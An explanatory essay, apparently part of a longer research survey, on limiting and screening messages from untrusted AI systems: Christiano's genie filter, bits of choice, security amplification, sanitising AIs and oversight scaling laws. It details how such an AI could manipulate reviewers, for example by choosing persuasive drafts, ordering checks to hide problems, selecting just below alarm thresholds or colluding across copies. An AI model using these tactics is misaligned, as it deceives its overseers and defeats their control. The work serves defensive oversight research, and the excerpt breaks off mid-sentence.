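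The trial is necessary because a stricter check can be harder to carry out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes how often a check lets a false claim through from how often the person performs it incorrectly. Opening the log is a better check than looking for a section on data handling, but only if the reviewer can read the log. The wording also matters if the company gives the same instructions to an AI judge. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* cites research in which rewording the rules changed how much AI judges agreed.

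If the company trains its AI on the verdicts, the AI may also learn to game the new instructions, for example by attaching a log that looks complete, much as Wen and colleagues' model learned to pass simple tests. The company would need to repeat the exercise with new reports, and could leave a few checks out of the instructions and use them in occasional audits.

### Answers written to defeat a critic

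Most of the faults in these studies were ordinary mistakes or deliberate ones meant to fool a human. Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries to mislead other people, and experts revised the flawed science solutions in *FindTheFlaws* to deceive non-experts. But as FAR.AI argued, training an AI on a critic's verdicts also pushes it to fool the critic. Recchia and colleagues say that errors from AIs trained to evade detection might look different.

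McAleese and colleagues came closest to a real contest between people inserting bugs and an AI critic. They asked contractors to check that the critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder for both people and critics to find. They also gave the contractors an updated critic twice during the work. But they didn't strictly enforce the check, and fooling a critic once in three attempts is much easier than fooling it consistently. No AI was being trained over thousands of rewards to get past the critic. The programs were also short, whereas a real fault may be spread over many files.

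One result from Wen and colleagues suggests that success in detecting planted faults may not carry over to faults that nobody planted. They tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier research, this method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write sabotaged code. It did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own models, which had picked up misleading habits from their training rewards, although bugs in that training make these models unusual.

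Debate experiments include some of the missing pressure, because the debaters are trying to win. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the researchers strengthened debaters by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to persuade the judge, and accuracy still improved. But choosing among a few drafts is fairly mild pressure compared with training an AI on every verdict. The gap in ability between the overseer and the AI it supervises also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 comparison of oversight methods across four games, in which debate worked best for a given gap, but every method, including debate, succeeded less often as the supervised AI became stronger.

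## Limiting what an untrusted AI can say to its reader

Critics and debates give the reviewer more to read, and an AI could have written any of it to influence her. Another defence is to limit what the untrusted AI can say. If the company with the calendar program accepts only a completed form instead of a long report, the reviewer doesn't have to resist an opening compliment, because the form has no space for one. Strict enough limits might leave the AI no way to influence her except by giving correct answers.

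### The genie and the filter

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano (2010) imagines an extreme case in which a genie in a bottle is far cleverer than all human scientists and engineers combined and wants to destroy civilisation. It can speak only through a filter that the bottle's owner controls. She can also destroy the genie or release it into another world, where it can't affect ours. The genie wants to be released more than anything else, which gives her some leverage. She can summon as many new genies as she likes.

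The owner should ask only for answers that a program can check, which rules out questions like "Is this a good plan?" A mathematical proof qualifies because checking each step is routine, even if finding the proof is extremely hard. A physical theory that has to account for a large set of unexplained measurements also qualifies.

Suppose she wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers. Her filter could block everything except valid proofs, but there may be many of those, and the genie could pick one that also contains a threat or a trick. In Christiano's version, the filter hides the proof and shows her only "yes" or "no". It accepts messages for ten minutes and always reports when the time is up, so the genie can't send a signal by answering early or late.

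A "yes" from this filter is reliable, because the genie can get one only by supplying a valid proof. It can cheat only by withholding a proof it could have found, and the owner destroys any genie that doesn't produce one, even an honest genie that had no proof to find.

The owner can recover a whole proof from these answers. On a computer, a proof is a string of 0s and 1s. She asks one genie for a one-digit proof, a new genie for a two-digit proof, and so on until one succeeds. Suppose that happens at four digits, though a real proof would be far longer. She then asks a new genie each time for a four-digit proof that starts with particular digits: 0 (no), 1 (yes), 10 (yes), 100 (no), 101 (yes) and finally 1010 (yes). She now has the shortest proof the genies could find and, among proofs of that length, the first in numerical order. If every genie did its best, none of them chose this proof,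 because each answer depended only on which proofs they could find.

This takes about two questions per digit. At ten minutes a question, a proof a trillion digits long would take about 38 million years. Christiano also describes a method that needs only about 80 questions, or roughly 13 hours. The owner finds the proof's length by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 40 questions. She then adds random conditions, each of which rules out half of all possible proofs. If there are 1,024 valid proofs, one condition leaves about 512 and ten leave about one. She needs up to 40 more questions to find the right number of conditions. After that, the filter can safely let a full message through, because only one proof will pass.

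An answer may be dangerous even if nobody chose it. Christiano suggests, as an example, that almost all cancer cures might also wipe out humanity. If that were true, the owner would probably get a lethal one even if the genie didn't pick it.

### Measuring how much the AI can choose

The random conditions also suggest a way to measure the genie's influence. It takes ten halvings to reduce 1,024 proofs to one, so a genie that can freely pick any of the 1,024 makes the equivalent of ten yes-or-no choices, or ten *bits*. An AI that can pick among N acceptable answers has this much room to steer its reader:

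*bits of choice = log₂ N*

| What the AI may choose | Number of options | Bits of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because only one answer is acceptable | 1 | 0 |
| "Safe" or "not safe" | 2 | 1 |
| The second at which a message arrives within ten minutes | 600 | 9 |
| One of 1,000 acceptable drafts | 1,000 | 10 |
| A tick or a cross for each of 25 checks | 34 million | 25 |
| The order in which to present 25 finished checks | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 84 |
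| A 300-word report with ten acceptable options for each word | 10³⁰⁰ | 997 |

Seemingly harmless freedoms can give an AI a lot of choice. Even if somebody else writes up all twenty-five checks in the calendar report, an AI that decides their order has 84 bits of choice and could put the worrying check where a tired reader is likely to skip it. The company can remove this freedom by fixing the order.

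An evaluator can also make requests that have only one correct answer, such as "List every outside address the program contacted, once each, in alphabetical order." The AI can still give a wrong answer, so somebody has to compare the list with the network log. Otherwise, the AI can give any list that looks plausible.

Having fewer bits makes rare tricks harder to find. Suppose one in a million acceptable drafts contains wording that would make the reviewer approve a bad report. If an AI can choose among only 1,000 random drafts, there is about a one in 1,000 chance that any of them contains such wording. If it can choose among a billion, about 1,000 of them would contain it.

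But limiting the number of bits doesn't limit the harm, because a single bit is enough to call a dangerous program safe. A one-word verdict also removes the thin sentence about employees' data that might have made the reviewer suspicious, so she may be worse off unless she has some other way to check. Bits also add up over many answers. An AI that answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about suppliers can send 1,000 bits in total, enough to favour one supplier in every close case.

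### Why the genies might cooperate

Christiano's method relies on many one-bit answers, so it works only if each genie cares mainly about its own release. Several commenters doubted that they would. Suppose all the genies want the owner to read a proof containing a hidden message that tricks her into freeing one of them. They could all hold back any proof that doesn't lead towards such a message, without communicating, because each could work out what the others would decide.

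In the faster method, a single false "no" could let the last genie choose among many proofs. Suppose there are 1,024 proofs, and a genie falsely signals "no" by staying silent when the owner asks for one that meets five random conditions. She would conclude that four is the most any proof can meet. About 64 proofs meet four conditions, so the last genie would have six bits of choice instead of none.

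A genie that stays silent dies as a result. Christiano first replied that it would therefore refuse to stay silent, since nothing a later genie could do would matter as much to it as its own release. He suggested using an AI that cares only about whether somebody presses a reward button before a punishment button. One commenter answered that an AI in control of the world might find an unforeseen way to undo its punishment. Another pointed out that an escaped genie could give the other genies some of what they wanted, which might be worth risking the punishment if it wasn't severe enough.

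Christiano came to agree that the argument had a gap, because nobody knows how to prove that a rational AI would take the reward. For example, the AI might suspect that it is in a simulation and will get the real reward only if its simulated self holds back. He later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all" and referred readers to comments by Wei Dai and cousin_it.

The idea still partly works, because the filter still checks every "yes". The calendar company could ask an untrusted AI for a set of appointments that makes the program contact an outside server. The company's software would enter them on an isolated computer and report only whether the program made contact. A "yes" would be a good reason to reject the program, but a "no" wouldn't be enough to approve it, because the AI might have missed a leak or found one and concealed it.

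Even a "yes" is only as reliable as the filter's software. Commenters argued about whether anyone could build a filter without security loopholes. One estimated that very good code has about one error in every 10,000 lines, and a proof checker needs far fewer lines than that. An isolated computer that runs an unknown calendar program is much more complicated, so the company should trust it less.

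### Splitting a message among many readers

By 2016 Christiano was working on *security amplification*, a different way to limit what reaches each reader. It combines many copies of an agent, either a person or an AI trained to imitate one, into a group meant to be harder to mislead than any single copy. He measures an agent's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly.

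The group splits a large question into small ones until no agent has to see the whole message. For the calendar report, one agent might see only a single address and a list of approved ones. Another might see the question "Does claim A follow from B and C?", where the letters stand for parts of the report that other agents hold. This agent can ask the others about those parts without reading the text.

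Christiano gives the example of an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". If each agent sees only one word of a message, none of them reads the phrase. An attacker would have to write a message that led the agents to produce the phrase themselves while discussing it, and the agents could make this unlikely by varying their wording at random. Splitting a message might therefore protect the agents from weaknesses that nobody knows about, whereas searching for weaknesses in advance allows only the ones found to be repaired.

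The small messages must be simple enough to be safe. Christiano estimates that one person writing a test message every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people about two million. He thinks that if they concentrated on messages that seemed likely to cause trouble, they could learn about as much as from 100 million random ones. He feels fairly safe assuming that 100 million random messages would include nothing that could corrupt a careful overseer, but he wouldn't assume this of 10³⁰. Choosing one of 100 million messages takes about 27 bits, and choosing one of 10³⁰ takes about 100. The order of the twenty-five checks alone gives an untrusted AI 84 bits of choice, so each agent would have to see very little.

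Having a large group examine every report this way would be slow. Christiano would train a single, faster AI to imitate the group, then build a new group from copies of that AI and repeat the process. Each round should remove some of the weaknesses the AI picked up from people, but it wouldn't remove weaknesses that the training itself introduced. This is a serious gap because *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates the main AI's ability to exploit this general kind of helper as high, though it rates the AI's incentive to do so as low.

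### Whether the whole group can still be attacked

In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach to AI safety, which included security amplification, was doomed. In the comments on *Prize for probable problems*, eric_langlois argued that protecting each agent doesn't protect the group. A group flexible enough to answer general questions can probably carry out any computation, including one an attacker describes in the message. He compared this to an attack on ordinary software in which the attacker adds no code but makes the program run pieces of its existing code in a harmful order.

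A report could do something similar by telling the reader to follow the steps in one section to settle the section before it. Each agent would carry out one sensible-looking step, but the untrusted AI would have decided the combined result. William Saunders added that people might have to accept this risk and hope that harmful messages are hard to find. In that case, splitting the message could make things worse, because an agent that sees only one step is less likely to notice the attack.

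Christiano awarded the comment $3,000 and said it showed why security amplification was probably harder than one might think. He had already acknowledged that a group of well-behaved agents might behave badly, and hoped to make groups more secure by combining them the same way individuals are combined. He also wrote that an earlier criticism had forced him to lower his goals, though he believed the scheme survived in a slightly different form. He eventually concluded that splitting messages this way couldn't work on its own, but still considered the general approach plausible.

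Christiano was less sure what to do about an argument that remains convincing no matter how finely the group divides it. The agents might accept the argument, examine the steps by which they accepted it, and find those convincing too, but the argument could still be wrong. He found it hard to think of a plausible example, and wondered whether people should call such an argument manipulative.

Few people seem to be working on security amplification under that name. A reader who searched the forum LessWrong found only one passing mention in three years. Related work continues, however. UK AISI's list of research problems recommends a debate protocol from 2025 and mentions recursive reward modelling, in which people judge harder tasks with help from AI assistants they have already trained. Like security amplification, these methods break a hard judgement into easier ones, but they don't necessarily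 hide most of the message from the person judging it.

### Two readers, one of whom sees the message first

*Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* proposes office rules to limit the influence of an AI that is somewhat more persuasive than any human. Only a few designated employees would talk to a newly trained model, and they would work in pairs. One would hold the conversation, and the other would approve each of the AI's messages before the first saw it. The two would come from very different backgrounds and would not be allowed to talk to each other directly.

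Suppose the approver and the reader would each be fooled by 30% of manipulative messages. If their weaknesses are unrelated, 9% of the messages would fool both of them, but if their weaknesses are the same, 30% would. This is a good reason to choose people who differ, though a technique that works on almost everyone would still get through.

The proposal assumes that persuasion takes time and that someone the AI has won over can't win over a colleague in the same way. It also assumes that people and automated systems can't easily detect manipulation, so the approver can't be expected to recognise a subtle trick. He could still enforce a simple rule, such as rejecting anything the task doesn't require. Under that rule he would reject the compliment and the mention of forty waiting colleagues, regardless of how he felt about them.

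Other rules limit the harm a mistake could cause. The designated employees couldn't change the company's code or access permissions, and the AI wouldn't remember them between conversations. They would start with text alone, and might receive only mathematical proofs, code or scientific writing. A weaker AI could rephrase the messages, which would remove some of the information the original AI could convey through its choice of words.

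The proposal also suggests limiting the AI to less than one message every four minutes, with an hour's break after each hour, which would allow fewer than 60 messages in an eight-hour day. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give some support to this kind of limit, since holding their AI to human length and speed removed its lead over coached debaters.

No superhuman persuaders are available to test such rules on. As the least bad option, *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* suggests training a strong model to steer conversations with a weaker one, which would stand in for the human readers. However, the strong model might learn to use strange inputs that confuse the weaker model but would have no effect on a person.

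### What the reader loses

Paired reading takes two people's time, but it lets the AI explain itself, which narrower limits often don't. A filter that lets through only a "yes" would discard most of what makes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis valuable. One commenter on Christiano's genie, who wasn't a mathematician, asked what anyone could do with such a proof that they couldn't do by assuming the hypothesis was true. Another replied that proving something so hard usually requires understanding deeper structures. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, brought major progress on a broader conjecture that mathematicians proved in full a few years later.

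Splitting messages has a similar drawback. If no agent sees a whole French sentence, the group will translate it less well, because the meaning of a word often depends on the rest of the sentence. Christiano accepted that after enough rounds, the system might know no French and could only recommend a dictionary. In the discussion of his prize, a critic objected that dividing tasks finely enough to make the scheme safe would make it less capable than other AIs. A developer under pressure from competitors would probably choose a more capable but less safe version.

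The limits also restrict honest AIs. If the company's form allows only "safe" or "not safe", an honest AI can't say that the program protects employees' data but turns off their computers' backups, a problem nobody thought to ask about. It also can't offer the kind of evidence Davidson wants to encourage, such as the name of the file that would settle the matter.

The AI can convey some of this evidence in very few bits. If the program has 500 files, choosing one for the reviewer to open takes about nine bits, compared with almost 1,000 for a short report in the AI's own words. The company could ask the AI for a verdict and a file for each check, in a fixed order, and have the reviewer look at the files herself. For unexpected problems like the backups, the company could add a box for a single sentence, and a second reader could decide whether the reviewer sees it.

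## An AI that reads each message first

The second reader who approves that single sentence could be an AI. If it were good enough, the company might not need the form. The untrusted AI could write a full report, and before the reviewer saw it, a sanitising AI would work out how each passage was likely to affect her.

Paul Christiano described this kind of protection in the comments on his short story about AI systems pushing humanity aside. Most people in the story never come across AI-powered manipulation, and Wei Dai asked how they could avoid it without shutting out everyone except AIs and people they already trusted. Christiano replied that automated systems would usually look at a message before he did and tell him its intended effect. He could then read it with that in mind or decide not to read it.

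Christiano expected screening to be only a minority of the defence. He would also ignore strangers. People who wanted his attention would often have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm, so they would risk a penalty for sending a manipulative message even if his systems recognised such messages late or only occasionally. The calendar company's reviewer has fewer options. She can't ignore the report, because reading it is her job. The AI that wrote it has no money to lose, though its developer can withhold a reward. An evaluation procedure therefore has to rely more on screening than Christiano would in the world he was imagining.

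He compared the problem to computer security. It didn't seem especially hard to him in principle, but he thought it might still be too hard for civilisation to cope with.

### The argument from parity

Suppose the untrusted AI tells the reviewer that forty colleagues are waiting, because it predicts that this will probably make her approve a bad program. A helper AI that can make the same prediction can warn her. Christiano concludes that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one.

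The clearest case is an attacker that writes a hundred versions of a report, estimates how likely each is to win approval, and sends the one with the highest estimate. An equally capable defender will reach roughly the same estimate for that version without writing the other 99 or finding out what the sender wanted.

Before warning her, the defender has to predict that the message will influence her for a reason she wouldn't endorse. Predicting that she will approve isn't enough, because good evidence also makes approval more likely. One rough test is to imagine telling her why the passage works. She would want to discount the forty colleagues if she learned that they were mentioned because hurried reviewers check less, but she wouldn't object to learning that the report named a file because the file settles the question.

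The helper should match the untrusted AI in information as well as ability. If the untrusted AI has read the reviewer's calendar and knows she is about to leave for the airport, it can ask for a quick approval just then, and a helper that hasn't seen the calendar may find the request harmless. An AI that received thousands of these reviewers' verdicts in training may also have learned what works on them, even if it couldn't explain it. The company should give the helper the same past verdicts, along with anything else the untrusted AI could have seen.

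### Correcting a distorted judgement

Christiano also gave a simple formal case, which uses three quantities:

- X is the judgement the reader would reach after ideal deliberation.
- X′ is the judgement she actually reaches.
- X″ is her AI's best guess at X after it has seen X′.

An attacker sends a message, M, to distort X′, hoping to mislead the AI and so move X″ too. Christiano claims that if the AI knows everything the attacker knows, including that the attacker sent M, the attacker can't predict which way M will move X″.

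The proof is short. Write E[X | information] for the best estimate of X, on average, given some information. Then:

*X″ = E[X | everything the AI knows, including M and X′]*

*attacker's forecast of X″ = E[X | what the attacker knows]*

The second line follows because the AI knows at least as much as the attacker. If the attacker expected X″ to be too high, the AI would know about that error too and would already have corrected it. Sending M doesn't change what the reader would conclude after ideal deliberation, so it doesn't change the forecast. The attacker therefore expects the same X″ whatever message it sends.

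Suppose the reviewer scores the calendar program's safety from 0 to 100. Before she reads the report, both AIs estimate X at 40, with a typical error of 10 points. Her own scores also have a typical error of 10 points, so the helper's new estimate should normally be halfway between 40 and her score. Flattery adds 15 points to her score, which raises its average from 40 to 55. A helper with no information about the flattery then estimates 47.5 on average, so the attacker gains 7.5 points. A helper with that information subtracts the 15 points first and stays at 40 on average.

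The attacker can still make the human's judgement count for less, even without steering the helper. Christiano notes that if M predictably changes X′, the AI will treat X′ as less informative about X. Suppose the effect of the flattery varies by about 10 points from day to day. The helper can't tell exactly how much to subtract, so it should move only a third of the way towards the reviewer's corrected score instead of half.

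This result protects X″, the corrected verdict, but most evaluation procedures use X′, the reviewer's own click. To benefit from the correction, the company would have to let the helper adjust her verdict, which would in effect make the helper the judge. A warning before she reads is less drastic because it tries to prevent X′ from being distorted.

Christiano listed other ways in which reality is messier. Nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation. He also wouldn't want an AI to treat his judgement merely as evidence, because the AI is supposed to leave him in control. Other people's opinions are evidence about X too, so an attacker that knows something about those people can have an advantage over the defender.

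### Manipulation by selection

Dai doubted that a filter could recognise manipulation in an ordinary-looking conversation. He imagined an attacker telling an AI assistant to talk to Christiano in the attacker's name, possibly for a very long time, until Christiano adopted some ideology and began to spread it. The assistant would also try not to set off Christiano's filters. Dai asked for an example of a sentence the filter might produce about such a message.

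Christiano said that this depended on the attack, and later worked through a simple one. The attacker's AI generates a few replies a person might naturally give and sends the one that moves the reader most towards the attacker's conclusion. Any one of these replies could have come from an honest person. The harm comes from always choosing in the same direction, so that small errors add up.

Suppose the reviewer asks the untrusted AI ten questions about its report. For each question, the AI drafts eight replies that an honest AI might have written and sends the one most likely to convince her that the program is safe. Persuasiveness can be scored so that ordinary replies average zero and have a *standard deviation*, or typical distance from the average, of one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the most persuasive of eight replies scores about 1.4 on average.

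| Messages | Average total if the AI sends the best of eight | Standard deviation of an honest AI's total | How often an honest AI would reach that total by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1 in 13 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 1 in 150 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 10 | 14.2 | 3.2 | 1 in 300,000 |

The helper can learn almost nothing from one message but a great deal from ten, because the attacker's gain grows in proportion to the number of messages, while the spread due to chance grows only with the square root of that number. Christiano made this argument in reply to Dai, saying that a defender as capable as the attacker will notice after a few messages that the errors all push towards the same conclusion.

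The helper could raise an alarm whenever the total over ten messages passes 9.5, which is three times the spread expected by chance. About one honest conversation in 740 would set off the alarm, and it would catch about 99% of conversations in which the AI always sent the best of eight drafts. An equally strict rule applied to each message separately would catch only about 1% of the selected messages. A limit on each message wouldn't help much either, since choosing among eight drafts takes only three bits.

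An AI that knew about the alarm could select less often. If it selected for only two of the ten replies, it would add 2.8 to the total, less than the chance spread, and the helper would rarely notice. At that rate, it would add about 28 over 100 messages, against a chance spread of 10, which is suspicious again. So the alarm limits how far an AI can push someone without being noticed, and the limit per message gets tighter as the conversation goes on.

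The helper can do this only if it has a running total. If the company starts a fresh copy of the helper for every answer, the total resets to zero. The company could store the total in a file and give each new copy that number without the earlier messages.

### Telling selection from good reasoning

The alarm also depends on knowing that ordinary replies average zero. If the calendar program really is safe, an honest AI's replies might average 1.4 because the evidence is good, and after ten messages the total would again be about 14.

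Christiano conceded that a defender might be unable to tell whether a reply is surprisingly persuasive or whether sound reasoning leads to the same conclusion. The defender may be able to predict which of two replies will push the reader further. But it has seen only the reply the attacker chose, while the attacker has seen all the natural replies it could have sent.

A helper with the same evidence could draft its own replies and compare them with the untrusted AI's. If the helper's honest drafts average zero and the untrusted AI's replies keep scoring 1.4, the untrusted AI is probably selecting replies for their score. If the helper's drafts also average 1.4, the evidence probably explains the score. Christiano thought the difficulty could arise only when the right conclusion depends on something that other people know but the reader and her AI don't, or when she wants to leave part of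 the question to a process involving other people.

That exception could cover a lot of real work. An AI that has spent a week testing a program will have information that a helper with ten minutes to read the report lacks. The company can reduce the gap by giving the helper the test records and letting it repeat some of the tests. This doesn't work for evidence that exists only in somebody's memory, or for claims the company can't check.

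### Errors that nobody can recognise

Dai's deeper worry was that an AI could imitate a normal human philosophical conversation about what people ought to do while steering it towards a particular conclusion. That conclusion might be false, and Christiano and his AI might both be unable to find the error. Dai later raised much the same problem about Davidson's detectors.

Christiano said he had misunderstood what kind of attack Dai meant. He had been thinking of attacks on people going about their ordinary business, while Dai was thinking of people trying to answer hard questions together, some of whom might be sabotaging the discussion. Christiano's story covers a short time, and he hoped people could put off moral reflection until the most dangerous period was over. Until then, they could tell their AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good.

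His main concern was that people might refuse to wait, keep arguing online and tell their AIs not to protect them from manipulation in those arguments. He also worried that communities might never recover their trust in each other afterwards.

Postponing the question is reasonable if it can wait. The calendar company doesn't need to postpone it, because somebody can run the program and see where the data goes. But a developer judging an argument for an AI safety plan may be unable to wait or to check the answer. A helper with full parity might predict that the argument will convince the reviewer, but be unable to determine whether it should.

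Christiano answered this only in part. He suspected that knowing how to manipulate a process of reasoning is roughly the same as being able to recognise manipulation of it, and that this holds, though more loosely, even where the line between reasoning and manipulation is unclear. Dai kept asking how an AI would calculate how far a message had led someone from ideal deliberation. The simple formal case doesn't answer him, since it assumes that X exists and the AI can make unbiased guesses about it. If both AIs share a mistaken idea of good reasoning, X″ can be wrong from the start, even without an attack.

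### Filters that decide which changes of mind are allowed

Dai also tried to design a filter himself. In it, Christiano's AI would model the range of things Dai might naturally say, and treat any message outside that range, or near its edge, as a sign that another AI had manipulated him.

But people change their minds, so the filter would have to predict how Dai's views might develop. If he reached a conclusion it hadn't predicted, his own AI might warn him that mentioning it would make Christiano's AI more suspicious and more likely to block him, and he might then keep quiet. Dai feared that moral and philosophical progress would come to depend more on what filters predicted and let through than on what people thought. A mistake in the filters could also become permanent, because someone proposing a better filter would look just like someone trying to corrupt the existing one.

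Christiano replied that he meant for the defender to examine what a message was likely to do, not to guess whether its sender was malicious or compromised. The defender could then object to a specific flaw in an argument without judging the person making it. But he agreed that his proposal would look a lot like Dai's in the case that worried Dai, where errors accumulate over many natural-sounding messages.

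The essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, which draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, considers the same danger for whole societies. It suggests building AIs that can tell manipulative content from useful information, so that people can filter what they read or add disclaimers to it. But in its pessimistic scenario, people need protective filters to stay sane, and groups with different ideologies become almost completely isolated. It also warns that even careful attempts to ensure truthfulness may lock in people's existing biases. The essay rates persuasion as perhaps ten times less serious than more standard AI risks, but calls this comparison confusing because the two overlap.

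A company can have this problem on a small scale. If its helper has learned from past reports what a normal one looks like, it may flag the first report that mentions a program turning off employees' backups. An AI that the company trains on the resulting verdicts will learn to leave such things out. The reviewer may never find out about them, because she no longer receives the reports that mention them. This should be less likely if the helper looks for a specific flaw in the claim about backups, as Christiano suggests. The company could also give the reviewer a random sample of blocked reports to check.

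### When the defender is weaker

How much does parity matter? Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often a weaker AI can successfully oversee a stronger one. They measured ability with *Elo ratings*, a system from chess that turns the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning:

*chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))*

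Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A player rated 200 points lower wins about 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9%.

Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They then had models play four games and rated each model separately on attacking and defending in each one. This let them estimate how skill at a particular kind of oversight varies with general ability.

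| Game | What the defender must do | Estimated success against an AI 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, identify one secret killer through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two AI debaters is right without seeing the source they are arguing about | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Recognise that a program contains hidden harmful behaviour | 10.0% |
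| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company during five simulated months | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time, so 51.7% is barely an improvement.

The estimates assume *nested oversight*, in which a trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, and each figure uses the number of steps that gives the best overall chance. Suppose equally able AIs each win a game half the time, and general ability translates fully into skill at the game. Overseeing an AI 400 points stronger in one step then succeeds 9% of the time. Adding an AI halfway between them gives two steps with a 24% chance each, or about 6% overall, so the extra step lowers the chance of success.

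Now suppose the rules give the defender a 400-point head start. A single step then succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76% of the time, for an overall success rate of 58%. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that the defender starts with an advantage and gains more from extra intelligence than the attacker does. For the calendar company, this could mean requiring a network log with every report and letting the helper run the program itself.

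The percentages are rough. The models' general ratings ranged only from 1103 to 1377, so the figures for a 400-point gap come from extending fitted lines beyond the data. In the actual Backdoor Code games, even the strongest attackers didn't do much better than 50% against the weakest defenders. Engels and colleagues also told the models to behave deceptively instead of training them to, and many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person. The models date from early 2025 or before, so today's could behave differently.

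None of the games tests a sanitising AI directly, and the more detailed results are more encouraging than the percentages. In Mafia, greater general ability improved detection more than deception. On one set of debate questions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge. More capable models produced more working backdoors, but the working ones were no more likely to escape notice. So attackers don't necessarily gain an advantage as all AIs improve, and the danger comes from relying on a defender much weaker than the attacker.

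A developer could match the untrusted AI's ability by using a copy of it as the sanitising AI. But if the AI is untrustworthy, the copy may collude with it, as Karnofsky feared. An older model that people have good reason to trust will usually be weaker. The developer can make up for some of that weakness by giving the older model more information and time, and can also keep the untrusted AI from learning about particular reviewers. I expect this to work better for reports with checkable evidence than for arguments about philosophy or AI safety plans.

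### What to do with a suspect message

When a sanitising AI suspects a message, Christiano mentions that it could filter the message, add a caveat, or give the information to arbiters or to systems that track reputations. He would choose the remedy to suit the attack. If a message is likely to make the reader believe something false, the AI should explain the possible error. If it contains a threat, the AI should help her follow whatever policy on threats she has chosen.

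The company could *block* the report, so that the reviewer never sees it. This gives the best protection against a threat or very effective flattery, because nothing has to be undone afterwards. But blocking is a bad response to an honest report with an unusual finding, and a company that blocks too readily could end up with the kind of filter Dai described.

The AI could *annotate* the report. A note such as "The calendar was empty during the data test" points the reviewer to where she should look and leaves the decision to her. Annotation is the natural response to a judgement lapse, which deleting text can't fix. But she still reads the original text, and warnings have had mixed success against persuasion. A specific note about something she can check seems more promising than a general warning that the report may be manipulative.

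The helper could instead *pass the report with a record*. The reviewer sees the report unchanged, and the helper records the suspected manipulation for later. This doesn't protect the current verdict, but it suits weak evidence, such as one reply that is slightly more persuasive than usual, because later replies may show a pattern. If they do, the company can reopen earlier decisions. In the meantime, it can leave suspect verdicts out of the AI's training.

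Whether the helper should block a report, add a note or do neither depends partly on how likely the report is to be manipulative. Suppose it takes 100 hours to repair the damage from a manipulative report that succeeds, and 10 hours to redo an honest report that the helper blocks. A note takes the reviewer an hour to check and stops half of the manipulative reports from succeeding. Without a note or a block, they all succeed.

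| Chance that the report is manipulative | Average cost of blocking | Average cost of annotating | Average cost of passing with a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.5 hours | 13.5 hours | 25 hours |
| 5% | 9.5 hours | 3.5 hours | 5 hours |
| 0.5% | 10 hours | 1.3 hours | 0.5 hours |

With these invented figures, the company should block the most suspicious report, annotate the middle one and only record its doubts about the last. If a mistake could lose the company far more than 100 hours, it should block reports at much lower levels of suspicion.

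How well *rewriting* works depends more on the kind of manipulation in the report. It handles compliments well, and it removes much of the advantage the untrusted AI gained by choosing among drafts for their wording, even if the helper never noticed the selection. It can't fix a misleading choice of facts, and it might smooth over an awkward sentence that would have made the reviewer suspicious.

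Rewriting also gives the helper the most power, because the reviewer reads only its words. If the helper misreads the report or slants the rewrite toward a verdict it favors, she may have no way to tell. The company should keep the originals and have someone who isn't judging those reports compare a sample of them with the rewrites.

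## Automatic screens in use, and what they cost

Researchers already use software to screen an AI's answers before people or programs judge them. Most of these screens do a narrower job than Christiano's sanitising AI would, such as removing offensive text or detecting one kind of lie.

### Replacing an answer before anyone sees it

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compared assistants trained with different *user simulators*, AI models that play the human user during training. In the study, 283 paid participants each worked on a piece of writing, such as a blog post, over at least five turns. At each turn, they saw two assistants' answers side by side and chose the better one. They preferred an assistant trained with a simulator based on real users' messages to one that hadn't been trained with a simulator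 58% of the time. An assistant trained with a simulator that only role-played a user won 51% of the time, which could be chance.

Before an answer appeared in a participant's browser, the software sent it to OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flags harmful content. If the classifier flagged the answer, the software discarded it and asked the assistant for new answers until one passed. Participants could also report a worrying answer with a button, but nobody did. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the screen worked, because blog posts rarely call for anything harmful. The classifier also isn't designed to detect manipulation, so it wouldn't flag an answer for complimenting the reader.

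Requesting a new answer whenever the screen flagged one was a sensible way to protect participants, but it would be a poor defence against an untrusted AI. Suppose a screen misses one manipulative answer in five. If the AI manipulates in every draft, the software will keep requesting drafts until the screen misses one, after five drafts on average, and the reader will always see a manipulative answer. Asking again helps only if the AI manipulates occasionally, because the replacement is then probably honest.

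Limiting the number of retries would fix much of this. The software could send the request to a person after a second flag. If the screen also flags 5% of honest drafts, and its mistakes are independent, an honest AI will get two flags in a row about once in 400 answers, while an AI that always manipulates will get them 64% of the time.

### Using a lie detector to decide who labels an answer

A screen can also help a developer decide which answers deserve an expert's time. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested a method from FAR.AI called SOLiD, short for Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors. It works like this:

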